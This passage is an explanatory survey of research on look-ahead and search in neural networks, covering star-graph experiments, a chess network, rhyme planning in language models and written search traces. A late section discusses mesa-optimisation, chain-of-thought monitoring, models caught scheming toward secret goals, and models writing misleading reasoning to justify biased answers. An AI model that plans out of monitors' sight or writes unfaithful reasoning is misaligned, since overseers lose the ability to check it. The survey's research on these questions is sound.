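Three layers give a horizon of 2 steps, six give 9, and ten give 129. The horizon nearly doubles with each added layer because a node can combine its stored information about its surroundings with the information that nodes at the edge of that region have stored about theirs.

By this formula, a 40-layer network could look more than 100 billion steps ahead, so the number of layers alone does little to restrict a modern model. Width and prompt length are the real limits, because the network in the proof gets wider as the number of nodes grows, and the prompt has to list every edge. Most problems that call for search, such as chess, have far too many possibilities to list in a prompt or store side by side in a network. The doubling method can look far ahead in a graph that fits into the prompt, but it doesn't help when the solver has to generate the graph as it goes.

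### What a network can represent and what it learns

Even if some setting of the parameters provably solves a problem, training may not find it. Training favours whatever reduces the loss soonest. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search through an idealised form of training, but only with carefully chosen data.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show that training on problems too hard for a transformer can make it worse at those it is able to solve. They analysed a simplified transformer with L layers and proved that it can solve connectivity if the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes, is at most 3^L. Two layers can handle a diameter of 9, and three layers 27. If most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns a general algorithm.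 Training on larger graphs instead leads it to learn a crude rule based on how many edges each node has, because that is the best it can do on examples it can't solve. When Ye and colleagues removed the oversized graphs from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

A similar gap appears in checking plans, which matters for search because a searcher has to evaluate its candidates. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked when a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check longer ones. For example, a plan might put coloured balls into a bag and take them out. If the rules forbid adding a red ball when one is already there, or removing one that isn't, the network can tell whether the bag contains a red ball by counting the additions and removals. Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn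 to check plans of this kind at any length. If the rules allow actions that change nothing, the task looks almost the same to a person, but the counts are no longer enough, and the network has to find the last action that affected the red ball. For some problems of this second kind, the theory predicts that a transformer won't generalise to longer plans.

### A puzzle that requires look-ahead

To find out how far ahead networks learn to look, researchers need a task in which guesswork and surface clues are useless. The most widely studied one is the star graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. Here is an example with three branches of three nodes:

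```
        ┌── 7 ── 2 ── 9
   4 ───┼── 1 ── 8 ── 5
        └── 6 ── 3 ── 0
```

The model has to find the path from the start, node 4, to the target, node 5. It receives only a list of the edges, not the drawing. The edges come in random order, for example "8 5, 4 7, 3 0, 1 8, 4 6, 2 9, 4 1, 6 3, 7 2", and are followed by the start and the target. The numbers are random labels that change from one graph to the next.

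The correct first step is to node 1, but nothing near the start indicates this. Nodes 7, 1 and 6 each have one edge to the start and one leading away from it, and the branches are equally long, so a guess is right one time in three. The model could follow all three branches outwards to find the one that ends at 5. Working back from the target is easier because there is only one path to follow. The edge "8 5" leads to 8, the edge "1 8" leads to 1, and 1 is next to the start. Either way, the model has to work out the end of the path before it writes the beginning.

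Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced this task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* and found that models failed it. They trained small transformers from scratch, further trained GPT-2 Large, a larger transformer that had already learned from ordinary text, and tested Mamba, a different type of network. Each model learned from up to 200,000 graphs until it reproduced all the training answers. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right branch about as often as they would have by guessing, or about one time in five when there were five branches.

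Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the failure to how next-token training presents the answers. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself. This is called teacher forcing. In the example, the full answer is 4, 1, 8, 5. To predict the 8, the model receives the 1 and only has to find the edge that starts with 1. The next step works the same way. The model learns this lookup quickly, and then has nothing more to learn from any token except the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's unintended cues.

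The first step remains, and it is very hard to learn on its own. The model has to combine several operations in the right order, and training gives no signal that a combination is partly correct, because one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node. If each stage had ten candidate operations, a three-stage method would be one of 1,000 combinations and a five-stage method one of 100,000.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a trained model a random first step, it almost always followed that branch to its end, even if the target was elsewhere. When they trained models to write the path backwards, from the target to the start, even small ones solved the task, because every step was then a simple lookup. In a third experiment, they replaced the earlier answer tokens with placeholders, which made the shortcut impossible. Most of the models then failed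 to learn even the training examples. On some of the easier graphs, however, they succeeded, and learned the later nodes before the earlier ones.

This failure differs from the accumulation of small mistakes, which is a more familiar objection to language models. With a 1% chance of error per token, a text of 200 tokens contains at least one error about 87% of the time. A program that checks the model's output and returns to an earlier point might repair such errors. It can do less when the model's first step is no better than a guess, because the model's output then doesn't help it choose which branch to try.

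### Small changes that make the task learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected, but did not test, that the same problem affects harder tasks. A novelist, for example, may need to plan the backstory before writing the conflict that it later resolves, and a model trained on finished novels might learn only to continue from what is already on the page. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the claim is unfounded or at least very limited, because standard models can learn the star-graph task after minor changes to it.

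Frydenlund trained small transformers with eight layers and confirmed the failure, which occurred even on graphs with only nine nodes. When he hid some of the earlier answer tokens during training or replaced them with random ones, both common ways of adding noise, the models learned the task on small graphs. In the example above, suppose training hides the 1 and asks for the 8. The model cannot look up the edge from 1, so it has to step back from the target, 5, to its neighbour. That step is the first half of the method it needs to find the 1. Training now includes a shorter version of the problem, and the model can extend what it learns there.

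The order of the edges also mattered. Because attention reaches only earlier positions, the network has to link two edges differently depending on which comes first in the list. When Frydenlund listed each branch's edges in order, but still mixed the branches together, the models learned the task without hidden tokens. In all these experiments, the models succeeded less often as the branches grew longer or more numerous.

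Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, obtained better results with a wider variety of graphs. They generated a practically unlimited supply of connectivity problems and found that small transformers can learn to search if the training data have the right distribution. They then extracted the algorithm from the trained networks. For every node, the network keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it, and each layer enlarges these sets by combining them. Training can therefore sometimes find an algorithm close to the doubling method in the theory.

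But the networks had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs, and adding parameters did not help. Letting the model write out its search didn't solve the problem either. Frydenlund also points out a gap between the two lines of work, since Saparov and colleagues solved star graphs only with networks in which each position can use later text as well as earlier text. On other graphs, they tested networks that can use only earlier text, as ordinary language models do.

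### The depth ceiling

These experiments left it unclear whether larger models would do better and which condition determined success or failure. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) studied both questions in *The Depth Ceiling* by testing models ranging from a tiny transformer to GPT-5.4 on star graphs of varying depth.

In their version, the model outputs only the first step, which is node 1 in the example. This removes the teacher-forcing shortcut, since there are no earlier answer tokens to copy from. The depth m is the number of nodes on each branch, which is also the number of steps needed to trace the path back from the target to the start. Xu and colleagues began at m = 3, because at m = 2 the model can just output the target's neighbour. They trained a fresh copy of each model for each combination of depth and number of branches, so no model could learn an easy version first and build on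 it.

To compare graphs with different numbers of branches k, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

`skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)`

A skill score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance. With three branches, a model that is right two times in three scores 0.5. A model counts as capable of a given depth if it beats guessing for at least one of the five numbers of branches tested (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). The margin must be one that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. The results were as follows.

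| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None; three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Qwen is a family of models with public parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. All the models except the small transformer had already learned from large amounts of text. Outsiders could not train GPT-5.4 further, so Xu and colleagues tested it with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Without examples, it reached a depth of 5.

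Larger models were much better at handling graphs with more branches. The small transformer could not handle ten branches at depth 3, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Qwen solved these graphs perfectly. Both models failed at depth 4. The size of the graph doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-4o mastered 31-node graphs with ten branches of three nodes but not 13-node graphs with two branches of six.

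A lack of layers does not explain the failure at depth 4 either. The small transformer had eight layers, and versions with 16 and 32 still failed. Training usually had two stages. The network first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought its accuracy to the level of guessing. It then either jumped quickly to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training examples and never improved on new graphs. We would expect this if learning only part of the method never improves the network's predictions.

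In the successful small networks, attention followed the path in reverse. The earlier layers attended to the target and the later ones to nodes closer and closer to the start. Xu and colleagues call this a backtracking strategy, although the network doesn't abandon failed attempts. Only one path leads back from the target, so the network never has to compare alternatives, and by the definitions used here it has learned look-ahead rather than search.

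Models could apply the method to deeper graphs than they could learn it from. After training only on graphs of depth 5, the best models performed better than chance on graphs up to depth 8, although models trained directly on depths 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing. On deeper graphs, 95% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, but not the first node. It had apparently traced the path back from the target and stopped too early.

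The models got past this limit when they could write the steps down. Xu and colleagues trained them to write the path backwards, which in the example means 5, 8, 1. The large models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even at depth 20, the greatest depth tested. Because the researchers supplied the method, this shows that the steps are easy to carry out in writing, but not whether a model would find them alone. The result is consistent with Saparov and colleagues' finding that written search failed on larger graphs, because their models had to write out a depth-first search with choices and dead ends. Tracing a path back through a star graph involves neither.

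A final experiment separates what the small transformer can represent from what it can discover by itself. After it had learned to write the path backwards, Xu and colleagues removed the written steps one at a time, so it had to do more and more of the work internally. With two branches, it eventually solved graphs of depth 6 in a single pass, twice the depth it had discovered by itself. With three or more branches, it still got no further than depth 3, possibly because the network was too small.

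### Reconciling the results

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Saparov and colleagues trained on shallow problems as well as deep ones, and each additional step of depth requires one more repetition of the same operation. A network that has learned to look two steps ahead can extend the method to three, then four, and Xu and colleagues report that networks trained this way could look at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. Frydenlund's hidden tokens also provide easier versions of the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan provided no easier versions and did not test very shallow graphs, so they saw only failure. The limit of three to five steps applies when a model has to learn the whole method at once from correct final answers.

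That is an unusual way to learn, because ordinary text mixes easy and hard problems, and textbooks even put them in order. A large language model has therefore probably been trained on many shallow versions of a planning problem before it sees a deep one. This would make the ceiling less important in practice, but GPT-5.4 was trained on such text too and still couldn't get past seven steps on a puzzle that a child could solve on paper.

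The exact numbers should be read with some caution. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 graphs for each setting, and both it and GPT-5.4 were tested on only 100. With ten branches, 26 correct answers out of 100 were enough to count as success, so a depth of seven means detectable look-ahead rather than reliable performance. GPT-5.4's average skill with examples in the prompt was only 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6. Results at depth 5 were also uneven, since the larger Qwen 3 succeeded with four or five branches but failed with two, three or ten, and GPT-4o failed only with four. A strict limit on depth would not produce such gaps, which suggest that models learn the method in only some training runs, in which case more data or more attempts might increase the depth they can reach. Xu and colleagues think this unlikely, because the failures are so abrupt and because more data didn't help the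 Qwen models.

Xu and colleagues think the ceiling has a practical benefit. Developers increasingly read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is planning something harmful, and this works only if the model can't plan without writing it out. If long plans have to pass through the written text, a monitor has a chance of seeing them.

This may not hold outside star graphs. The puzzle is designed to have no clues that could guide a guess, but a half-finished proof or program contains many, so a model with good intuition may need to look only a few steps ahead. Looking far ahead may also be less useful in proofs and programs, because the model would have to work out the consequences of each step instead of reading them from a list of edges.

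## Do trained models plan ahead internally?

A network can solve the star graphs in the previous section only by looking ahead. In chess or ordinary writing, a good move or word may also come from intuition, so researchers have to examine the network's activations to tell whether it looked ahead. They have done this mainly with a chess network and language models that write rhyming couplets.

### Reading activations and changing them

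The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. To test for look-ahead, they run the network on thousands of examples, record the activations at one point, and train the probe to use them to predict a later step. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that step.

Even if a probe can predict later tokens from a network's internal state, the network may not use that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

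To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change those activations partway through a forward pass and check whether the output changes. They can set some activations to zero (ablation), add a fixed pattern to them (steering), or replace them with activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). Suppose a probe can read the 6 in "4 × 6 + 9 − 9" from the activations just before the model writes the 4. The 6 may be readable only because 4 and 6 often appear together in such puzzles. But if erasing the information about the 6 makes the model less likely to begin with 4, the model was using that information to help choose the 4.

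Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough change will disrupt any network. To be convincing, an experiment must therefore show that the same change has much less effect elsewhere.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied both tools to Leela Chess Zero. They studied only the network that proposes moves, without its tree search. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It represents each of the 64 squares separately, as a language model does with tokens, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the representations of the squares involved.

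The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple pattern recognition might be enough for the easier ones. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move only loses a piece unless the rook move follows.

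For the patching experiment, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds:

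`log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )`

The largest effects in the middle layers came from the square where the third move would land, which is h4 in the example. Replacing this square's activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds that Leela gives to the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. When the researchers excluded this square, the altered square and the first move's target, the largest reduction from any of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

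The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move would land mattered most in the late layers. Information about the later move therefore seems to reach the first move's square partway through the network. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that carries some of this information. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pairing of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. The researchers set to zero only the weight that lets the first move's square draw on the third move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

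Some of Leela's other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between, such as a "rook head" for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues took the heads matching the piece that makes that move and blocked the information they draw from its destination square. This should hide what the piece could do once it got there. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

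These results come from carefully selected positions, so they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others. Jenner and colleagues also say that they tested look-ahead along a single line of play, not whether Leela compares several lines. This limitation matters more for the question of search.

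### Comparing two lines, and losing the right one

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison in 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of around one half. The two first moves began lines with different third moves. When Cruz patched the square of one line's third move, Leela often became more likely to choose the other line's first move. A single pass therefore seems to carry information about two continuations, and a later move in either one can affect the choice between them.

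Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead. In most types of five-move puzzle (counting both players' moves), patching the fifth move's square affected the model's choice of first move. In seven-move puzzles, a probe could predict the seventh move better from the trained model than from a random network, though not reliably.

The findings on the opponent's moves fit less well with the idea that Leela searches. A chess program that searches must test each line against the opponent's best reply, but in both studies the squares of the replies had little direct effect unless they coincided with the squares of Leela's own moves. Leela did represent the replies, since Cruz's probes could read them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz concedes that his evidence cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

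Even when look-ahead leads to the right move, Leela may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela would choose if the network stopped after each layer. It reports 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but Leela's final choice was a different move. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved, and cutting the same attention weight in layer 12 still made the winning move less likely.

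In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play, sensible in most games, was overriding the look-ahead. They steered the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

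Leela's training favored the winning moves over the safe ones. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value estimate was also higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. Even a very small external search that tried both moves and compared these estimates would therefore nearly always have corrected the network's choice.

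### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model faces a similar problem when it writes a rhyming couplet, because the second line has to lead naturally to a word that rhymes with the end of the first. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

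The researchers trained a second network to break the activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound.

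Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme. The model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". When the researchers inserted an unrelated word, either "rabbit" or "green", in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, the model normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

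*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls these examples persuasive but few, and notes that they come from a single closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce the study.

### How general is rhyme planning?

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the activations at an earlier position represent a later word or sound and help produce it. In backward planning, this representation also influences the words in between. A model without backward planning could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then use the first line to choose any rhyming word that fitted.

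They tested 23 open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyming sound to another, they used the difference between its average activations at the end of lines with each sound:

`steering vector = 1.5 × (average for new sound − average for old sound)`

Adding this vector at a single token was enough to change the line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

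To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads to a word like "light" more often than chance would, the line was worded to suit the rhyme. All the models showed this effect, though it was weaker in the smaller ones. In a separate experiment, steering a model towards a different answer to a question also changed the article before the answer, for example from "an" to "a" when the answer changed from "eye" to "heart". Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in language models with at least a billion parameters.

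The rhyme experiments are better evidence of planning at some steering positions than at others. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but that word sets the rhyme. Changing its activations is much like changing the word itself, and would alter the rhyme even in a model that looks back at the word only when it is about to produce the rhyme. The line break that follows is a better test because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

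Hanna and Ameisen first tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on an easier task, choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when needed. The researchers found features for the planned word before the model wrote "a" or "an". Suppressing these features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Planning one word ahead therefore seems to develop gradually as models grow.

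They found much less planning in couplets. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyming sound and amplified those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since these models rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without steering. But the words before the rhyme led to it no better in the steered lines than in the original ones. A Qwen model typically writes most of the line with little preparation. Features that mark the approaching end of the line then become active, and attention retrieves the rhyming sound from the first line. In some lines, the model prepared a few words ahead. For example, a "night" feature was active before it wrote "in the night".

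This conflicts with the backward planning that Maar and colleagues report for all their models, including Qwen 3. The difference may come from the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before the model filled in the last word, so only the wording of the second line could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, and these may have influenced the last word so strongly that the second line's wording had little further effect.

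In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared 14 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the bigger models, probes predicted the coming rhyme better at the line break than at the first word after it. Ma and Rui then patched activations to test whether the models used this information. For example, they inserted activations from a run in which the first line ended in "fear" into a run in which it ended in "fright". After one such patch, the model continued "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often models switched to the new rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

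| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B depended on the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect at the rhyme word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the line break rose to a peak of 63%. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 could reproduce about 90% of this peak. The figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the peak runs from 48% to 78%. However, the difference from the other models is much larger than this uncertainty, and steering produced the same pattern.

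Hanna and Ameisen agree with Ma and Rui that a model can hold readable information about a rhyme without having a plan. Both studies also found that Qwen 3 models mostly take the rhyme from the first line when they need it. The studies differ on how much model size matters. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen models planned better, though mostly over one or a few words. Ma and Rui found that larger models had more readable information, but size doesn't explain which model used it, since Gemma 3 27B did and the much larger Llama 3 70B didn't. Ma and Rui don't know whether this is due to Gemma's architecture or its training.

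The studies also measured different things. Ma and Rui tested whether the line break controls the rhyme, but not whether the words in between lead up to it. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B and found that its steered lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as its ordinary lines led to the original one. Gemma 3 27B is therefore the best-supported case of rhyme planning among these open models.

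### Does any of this count as search?

A process inside a network counts as search only if it represents several candidates, evaluates what each would lead to, and uses that evaluation to select one. The findings meet these criteria to different degrees.

| Finding | Several candidates | Evaluation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, one line of play | Not tested | Partly shown | Not tested |
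| Leela, two lines of play | Yes | Partly shown | Partly shown |
| Leela, lost solutions | Yes, in different layers | Partly shown | Look-ahead overridden |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Qwen 3 14B, "a" or "an" | Not tested | Not shown | Not shown |
| Gemma 3 27B, rhymes | Not tested | Not shown | Not shown |

Leela comes closest to search. Blocking information about what a piece could do after a future move changes which move the network chooses now. This suggests that it evaluates consequences, but nobody has identified a score for each line. Cruz's experiment is the best evidence that the network chooses between lines, because changing a later move in one line shifts the choice to the other. But it shows at most that the network compares two lines in parallel. Full search also uses the results to decide what to try next, and none of these studies found a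 network abandoning one line and starting another within a single pass.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had at least two candidate rhymes, but "rabbit" may have been stronger than "habit" just because the carrot in the first line suggests it. Every language model ranks many possible next tokens in much the same way, without comparing where each would lead. Researchers could test whether the model evaluates its candidates by changing the poem so that "rabbit" still rhymes and fits the topic but is hard to reach with a sensible line. If the "rabbit" feature then became weaker at the line break, the model would have taken the difficulty into account before it started writing the line. The experiments with Qwen and Gemma are even weaker evidence of search, since they show the influence of one planned word or sound and don't test whether several compete.

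### Why it matters where planning happens

AI safety researchers were asking about search inside networks before they had any of this evidence. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered whether training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, searching for outputs that score well on an internal objective. They called this mesa-optimisation. The internal objective could match the intended one on the training examples but differ from it elsewhere, so the network might pursue the wrong goal very skilfully. Jenner and colleagues suggest that chess networks like Leela could serve as test beds for studying these risks. Finding look-ahead does not show that a network has such an objective, and planning a rhyme is very far from having one.

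If models have to write out long plans, as the star-graph results suggest, overseers have a chance of finding those plans in the text. Hanna and Ameisen note that when researchers induced models to scheme, or work towards secret goals, they caught the scheming by reading the models' chains of thought. The internal plans that researchers have measured so far cover only a few words or chess moves. But larger Qwen models planned better, and the open models in these studies are much weaker than the strongest current ones.

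OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability can decrease because a model writes less before it answers, writes in a way that is harder to follow, or does more of its reasoning in its activations, and only the last would mean more hidden planning.

Even a very short hidden plan can make a long chain of thought misleading. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had been biased towards a wrong answer often wrote out reasoning to justify it. To do this, a model only needs to keep one answer in its activations while it writes, which is not much more than Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it planned to end a line with "rabbit".

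## Does writing out its reasoning make a model search?

The plans researchers have found inside networks cover a few words or moves at most. A chain of thought can hold much longer plans, because the model makes another full pass through its network for each token it writes. The model is using its chain of thought to search if the failures it writes down change what it tries next.

### Text as working memory

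A search program has to keep track of its current state, the options it has tried, the dead ends it has met and the point to which it should return. It normally stores these in variables. A language model can store them in its text, as in this short trace for the 24 game with 4, 6, 9 and 9:

```
1  Numbers: 4, 6, 9, 9. Target: 24.
2  Try 9 − 9 = 0. Numbers left: 0, 4, 6.
3  Try 4 + 6 = 10. Numbers left: 0, 10.
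4  0 and 10 can only make 0, 10 or −10. Dead end.
5  Back to 0, 4, 6. Already tried there: 4 + 6.
6  Try 4 × 6 = 24. Numbers left: 0, 24.
7  24 + 0 = 24. Target reached.
```

Line 4 evaluates an attempt and line 5 backtracks, but this is a search only if the failed attempt affects what the model writes in line 6. When the model writes line 6, attention can retrieve the numbers 0, 4 and 6 and the failed sum from the lines above, so no single pass has to do the whole search. However, the abandoned attempt stays in the text. This is harmless in seven lines, but in a trace of 20,000 tokens the model has to pick out the current state from hundreds of old ones.

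### Learning from recorded searches

People usually publish their solutions without the failed attempts, so ordinary text contains few complete searches. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when its training data include failed attempts. They used Countdown, a version of the 24 game with a variable target. Each problem had four starting numbers and a target from 10 to 100. They wrote 12 simple search programs, ran them on 500,000 problems and recorded every step as text. Some programs followed one line at a time to its end, while others examined several options at each level before going deeper. Only 57% of the recorded searches reached the target.

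A transformer with 250 million parameters learned from these records. Another of the same design learned from clean, correct solutions to the same 500,000 problems. On new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.27% of the problems and the second solved 25.73%, even though the first model's training data included only about 285,000 correct solutions.

The first model had to do the arithmetic itself, and made about two errors per trace. It did slightly worse than the average of the programs whose records it learned from, but it didn't simply copy one of them, since the states it visited overlapped only partly with those of any single program.

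Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, either on its own successful searches or with a reward for correct and short ones, which raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which the recorded search had failed, though another of the 12 programs might have solved many of those. The models solved only about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 programs had solved, but this is better evidence that they learned to search in ways their examples did not contain.

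Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, applied a similar method to Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make a solution impossible. Their training data came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each state n that A* finds, it calculates

`priority(n) = c(n) + h(n)`

where c(n) is the number of moves taken to reach the state and h(n) is an estimate of how many remain. In Sokoban, h(n) adds up the distances from the boxes to their nearest target squares. A* always continues from the state with the lowest total. The researchers recorded each state as A* found it and again when A* had finished with it, and trained a transformer to write this record followed by the plan.

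The researchers then trained the model to write shorter searches than those of the A* program it had learned from. For each training puzzle, the model wrote 32 searches, and the researchers kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the existing example. They trained the model on these searches and repeated the process twice more. The resulting model, Searchformer, found an optimal plan for 93.7% of 200 new puzzles, and its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

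The comparison with models that wrote only the plan is less flattering to written search:

| Model | Parameters | Puzzles solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| Plan only | 175 million | 90.0% |
| Plan only | 757 million | 92.2% |
| A* record, then plan | 45 million | 90.8% |
| A* record, then plan | 175 million | 93.2% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 93.7% |

Searchformer beat the largest plan-only model by three puzzles in 200, which is within the margin of error. In Sokoban, writing out the search mainly let a much smaller model do the same job. The benefit was clearer in finding the shortest path through a maze, where the plan-only models did much worse with 100,000 training examples or fewer, and their accuracy fell quickly as the mazes grew. This is what we would expect from Millidge's distinction, since an amortised solver needs many examples of similar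 problems, while a solver that works through each problem can manage with fewer.

### Backtracking without worked examples

Both of these models learned to search from records that a program had produced. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that had no such records, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to a language model that had only been trained to predict the next token. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. It was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked section, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

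During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a 2024 American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried alternatives. It suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often, which the researchers called an "aha moment". The released model, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from thousands of examples of human-like reasoning, so R1-Zero is clearer evidence that a model can pick up these habits without demonstrations. The next section covers whether reinforcement learning creates the ability or only strengthens what was already there.

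DeepSeek's example shows why such habits are hard to interpret. The model had to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, obtained an equation with x⁴, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation. In the published excerpt, it then starts the same way, by squaring both sides. This checking may well be useful, but the excerpt doesn't show the model exploring a different branch. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the longer reasoning helped, although longer calculations would help even without search.

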